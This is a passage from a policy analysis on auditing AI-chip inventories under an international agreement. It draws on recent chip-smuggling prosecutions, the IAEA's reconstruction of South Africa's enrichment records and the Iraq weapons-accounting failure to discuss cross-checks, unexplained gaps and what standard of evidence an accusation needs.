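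Comparisons between records become more precise when inspectors apply them to one plant and one month. Suppose a packaging plant received 500,000 memory stacks for a chip model that uses five stacks, and reported 90,000 finished chips. The remaining 50,000 stacks should be in its warehouse or recorded as scrap. If they aren't, the plant may have made as many as 10,000 unreported chips.

The checks also have to use records from different companies. TSMC makes the dies and packages many of the finished chips, so if it falsified one set of figures it could adjust the other to match. The memory comes from other companies, whose sales records TSMC does not control. That probably makes memory the best cross-check, even though the arithmetic is rougher than for packaging.

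Customs data are the easiest to falsify. In *Criminal Complaint*, a sworn statement for a smuggling case, BIS special agent Fox (2025) describes a New York shipping company that filed export declarations for "adapter" parts between March and May 2025. The company left the export classification blank and gave the destination as an air freight facility near Toronto. Fox believes that at least one consignment the company handled under the same description consisted of Nvidia chips and went to Hong Kong. Anyone counting AI chips in the customs data would have missed them.

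### What smugglers' records look like

Court cases from 2025 and 2026 show how the rest of the procedure might work against dishonest companies. Most of the details below are allegations, though two of the men involved have pleaded guilty.

Alan Hao Hsu, who pleaded guilty to smuggling AI chips, bought H100s and H200s through a company near Houston called Hao Global. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that the company was founded in 2014, did no business until October 2024 and used a vacant office with a fake address. It then bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Hsu acknowledged in writing that controlled goods could not leave the United States without a license. The supplier's file could have looked normal, with a registered buyer, a compliance statement and payment.

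An inspector working from that file could trace the chips as far as Hsu. The next papers were false, since Hsu described the first shipment as "Computer Servers" and sent it to Singapore, and from there it went to Hong Kong. Bank records were more revealing. According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), a US attorney said that more than $50 million in wire transfers from companies and people with ties to China had paid for the scheme. A retention mandate for chip records would not cover bank transfers, but it would have required Hao Global to record where it installed the chips. A missing entry should have made an auditor suspicious.

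The buyer in a Florida case had an even less plausible reason to need AI chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people who allegedly bought chips through a front company, Janford Realtor. Prosecutors say the company never completed a property deal. Maruccia, in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, quotes an Nvidia spokesman who said the company tracks all transactions in its GPUs, including second-hand ones. If Nvidia has such records, inspectors should ask for them first. The claim is hard to believe in full, because a broker who resells chips privately has no obvious reason to tell Nvidia.

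**Altered labels.** In May 2025 an undercover agent watched two men in a New Jersey warehouse cover Nvidia's labels with new ones for "Sandkyan", a brand that apparently does not exist. Fox reports that the new labels on the boxes had their own serial numbers and gave Taiwan as the country of origin. Agents seized about $30 million of equipment but could not determine the part or model of 23 baseboards, the circuit boards that hold several chips each. Fox mentions no attempt to read the numbers stored electronically in the hardware, which might have identified the baseboards.

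The men who wanted the equipment back had a better inventory. They thought a thief had taken it and agreed to pay $1 million for its return, but first sent six people with a list to count every item. Fox gives both that list and BIS's own. The lists use different descriptions, but the numbers agree if the items pair up as follows:

| The owners' list | BIS's list | Items on each |
|---|---|---|
| 91 H200 baseboards | 91 H200 baseboards | 91 |
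| 43 A100 modules | 20 A100 baseboards and 23 unidentified baseboards | 43 |
| 14 cards | 14 boxes of ten H200s | 14 |
| 2 servers and 29 motherboards | 31 servers of two models | 31 |

Both lists come to 179 items. If this pairing is right, the 23 unidentified baseboards were A100 models, which BIS could have learned from the smugglers' paperwork. An audit has to count chips, whatever units the companies use, because a total of items can easily mislead. One list has 14 cards where the other has 140 chips, and each of the 91 H200 baseboards held eight chips.

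The warehouse held only one invoice and two bills of lading. Agents found the bills of lading in discarded packaging, and both named a Massachusetts retailer as the seller. Records showed that the same retailer had sold a separate batch of 85 A100s to a Singapore company, which then shipped them from an address in Virginia under a Colorado company's name. In early June the papers for that batch first named a buyer in Germany, then one in Taiwan. The retailer's sales record did not change, but agents kept track of the chips by following the pallet, with secret help from an employee in Virginia.

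After the seizure, the alleged smugglers discussed what to tell BIS. One document listed nonexistent contracts, purchase orders and invoices that they would need to "fill in" once they had settled on a story. Benlin Yuan, the defendant, worried that some dates would be wrong. Published hashes would have made this much harder, because invoices written in June could not have been in an archive from April. The Massachusetts retailer's copy would also have contradicted any story with a different buyer.

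The Super Micro case is a harder test because the manufacturer and the government both inspected the goods. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, many of which went to China. In August 2025 the manufacturer's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), but prosecutors say these were dummies.

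The serial-level records appear to have helped the smugglers here, because they knew which numbers the inspectors expected. Before a Commerce Department visit in December, they allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies. A count that matched the list would have been falsely reassuring unless inspectors also switched on some randomly chosen servers to check the chips' identity.

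Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarizes claims that the defendants got shipment holds lifted, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped forge leases to suggest the buyer had enough data-center space. The landlord's records would have exposed a forged lease. Inspectors could also have asked for the electricity bill, since the 2,107 servers would have needed about 17 MW if they had eight chips each and were running. The buyer could reply that the servers were still in storage, but few honest companies would leave so much expensive hardware unused for months.

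Ting-Wei Sun, the broker who allegedly handled the stickers, pleaded guilty to four counts in autumn 2026, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. EconoTimes reports that Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that the third defendant is still at large.

In another March 2026 case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that three people tried to buy chips for China through Thailand. The indictment includes a December 2023 purchase order that lists the servers by model, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Purchase orders normally do this because the machines may not have been built yet, so an archive of them would be a poor substitute for dispatch records with serial numbers.

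Investigators relied on informants, an undercover agent, private messages and surveillance cameras, and neither Fox nor the Justice Department reports that a serial number led them to the goods. Sales records with serial numbers would have been most useful afterwards, for identifying the seized chips, finding their sellers and working out what was still missing. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers in one case entered China, and a list of serial numbers would let an inspector check whether the other 56 are where their owners say. The smugglers also tried to remove or copy the serial numbers, which suggests that they saw the numbers as a risk.

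If an eight-chip server costs between $300,000 and $500,000, $2.5 billion buys roughly 40,000 to 67,000 chips. One dishonest buyer could therefore account for a third to a half of the 130,000 chips missing in the worked example.

### South Africa's enrichment plant

Inspectors have reconstructed a secret program from its operating records before. South Africa joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material that autumn. It did not disclose that it had built and then dismantled six nuclear weapons until President F. W. de Klerk announced it in March 1993.

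The IAEA needed to know whether South Africa had made more weapons-grade uranium than it had declared. The material came from a pilot plant at Valindaba, which closed in 1990. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a product with more of the isotope uranium-235 and a waste stream with less. Because the process does not create or destroy the isotope, the amounts must balance:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

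Inspectors used the plant's accounts and daily operating records to calculate this balance over the plant's whole working life. The first results showed an apparent discrepancy. After more work, the IAEA concluded that the balance was consistent with the feed, given the normal uncertainty of such old data. It also compared records of the uranium issued to the weapons program with the uranium returned.

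South Africa had destroyed its weapon designs and many related documents before the announcement, so the routine production records were essential. Nobody had written them to persuade foreign inspectors, and falsifying years of daily entries consistently would have been very difficult. A foundry's test files and a data center's repair tickets could be useful for the same reasons.

The government's cooperation made the work much easier. It had given up its weapons, wanted other countries to believe it, and let inspectors visit sites and question the people who had run the program. A state that was still hiding AI chips would not help in this way.

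Chips would be easier to account for than uranium in one respect, because each chip has its own identifier, while one kilogram of uranium looks like any other. But auditors could not use the laws of physics to calculate how many good chips came from a wafer. South Africa's uranium came from a few sites under one government, while AI chips pass through thousands of companies. Auditors can also measure an enrichment plant's waste years later, but they cannot tell from an empty warehouse how many servers it once held.

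An accurate list of AI chips would not show what their owners had used them for. The first inventory in South Africa was correct but had the same limit. The IAEA spent more than a year checking the country's declared uranium before it learned that much of it had been inside weapons.

### What an unexplained gap justifies

Nuclear plants also have gaps in their accounts, which the IAEA calls "material unaccounted for". Its model agreement requires the agency to report the size of the gap and the limits of accuracy. Chip inspectors should do the same, and the parties should agree on the expected gap before anyone knows the result. If the parties expect a gap of 80,000 chips, give or take 30,000, based on known rates of scrapping and clerical error, 90,000 missing chips would be unremarkable but 130,000 would need an explanation.

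**Further inquiry.** Any gap justifies asking the last recorded holders what happened. How the missing chips are distributed among owners matters more than the total. Clerical errors should be scattered among thousands of owners, roughly in proportion to the chips each one had. If 50,000 of the missing chips last belonged to five resellers with the same accountant, inspectors should start there. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programs likely to be effective, and the smuggling cases support this view. Baker found that nuclear inspectors looking for secret facilities depend on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies as well as their own limited information. Inspectors under a chip agreement would need a way to receive such tips and the right to visit suspect sites quickly.

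**An allowance for hidden chips.** If inquiries fail, the other parties can assume that some of the missing chips are working in secret and plan for that. Suppose 100,000 H100s were in one hidden network and ran for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed:

100,000 chips × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, so this would be enough for a training run about 17 times as large. The same 100,000 chips spread among 6,000 unconnected owners would be far less dangerous. The allowance should therefore depend on how many of the missing chips one organization could plausibly have gathered.

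An audit could count a state's unexplained chips against its quota until the state accounts for them. If an agreement allowed a state 1,000,000 chips and 60,000 were unexplained, it could openly operate only 940,000. This would give the state a reason to search for the missing chips, though it would also penalize honest states with poor records. A state that had hidden 60,000 chips might willingly accept the lower limit, so inspectors would need to keep looking for them.

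A gap in the records cannot by itself justify an accusation. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, UN inspectors reported that Iraq had not accounted for large quantities of chemical and biological weapons material. The American and British governments treated this as evidence of hidden stockpiles. After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group found only old remnants and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Iraq had not kept good enough records of the destruction to prove it.

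An accusation should rest on evidence that carelessness cannot explain. For example, inspectors might find a chip running in a data center years after its owner certified its destruction, or a group of altered records that all concern one buyer. A single dummy server with a copied serial number would be stronger evidence than 10,000 missing entries, because nobody builds a dummy server by mistake.

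The accusation should also list the identifiers of the chips in question and their last recorded holders, so that the accused state can clear itself by producing those chips. If the accusation gave only a rough total, such as "about 50,000 chips", the state would have no way to prove its innocence.
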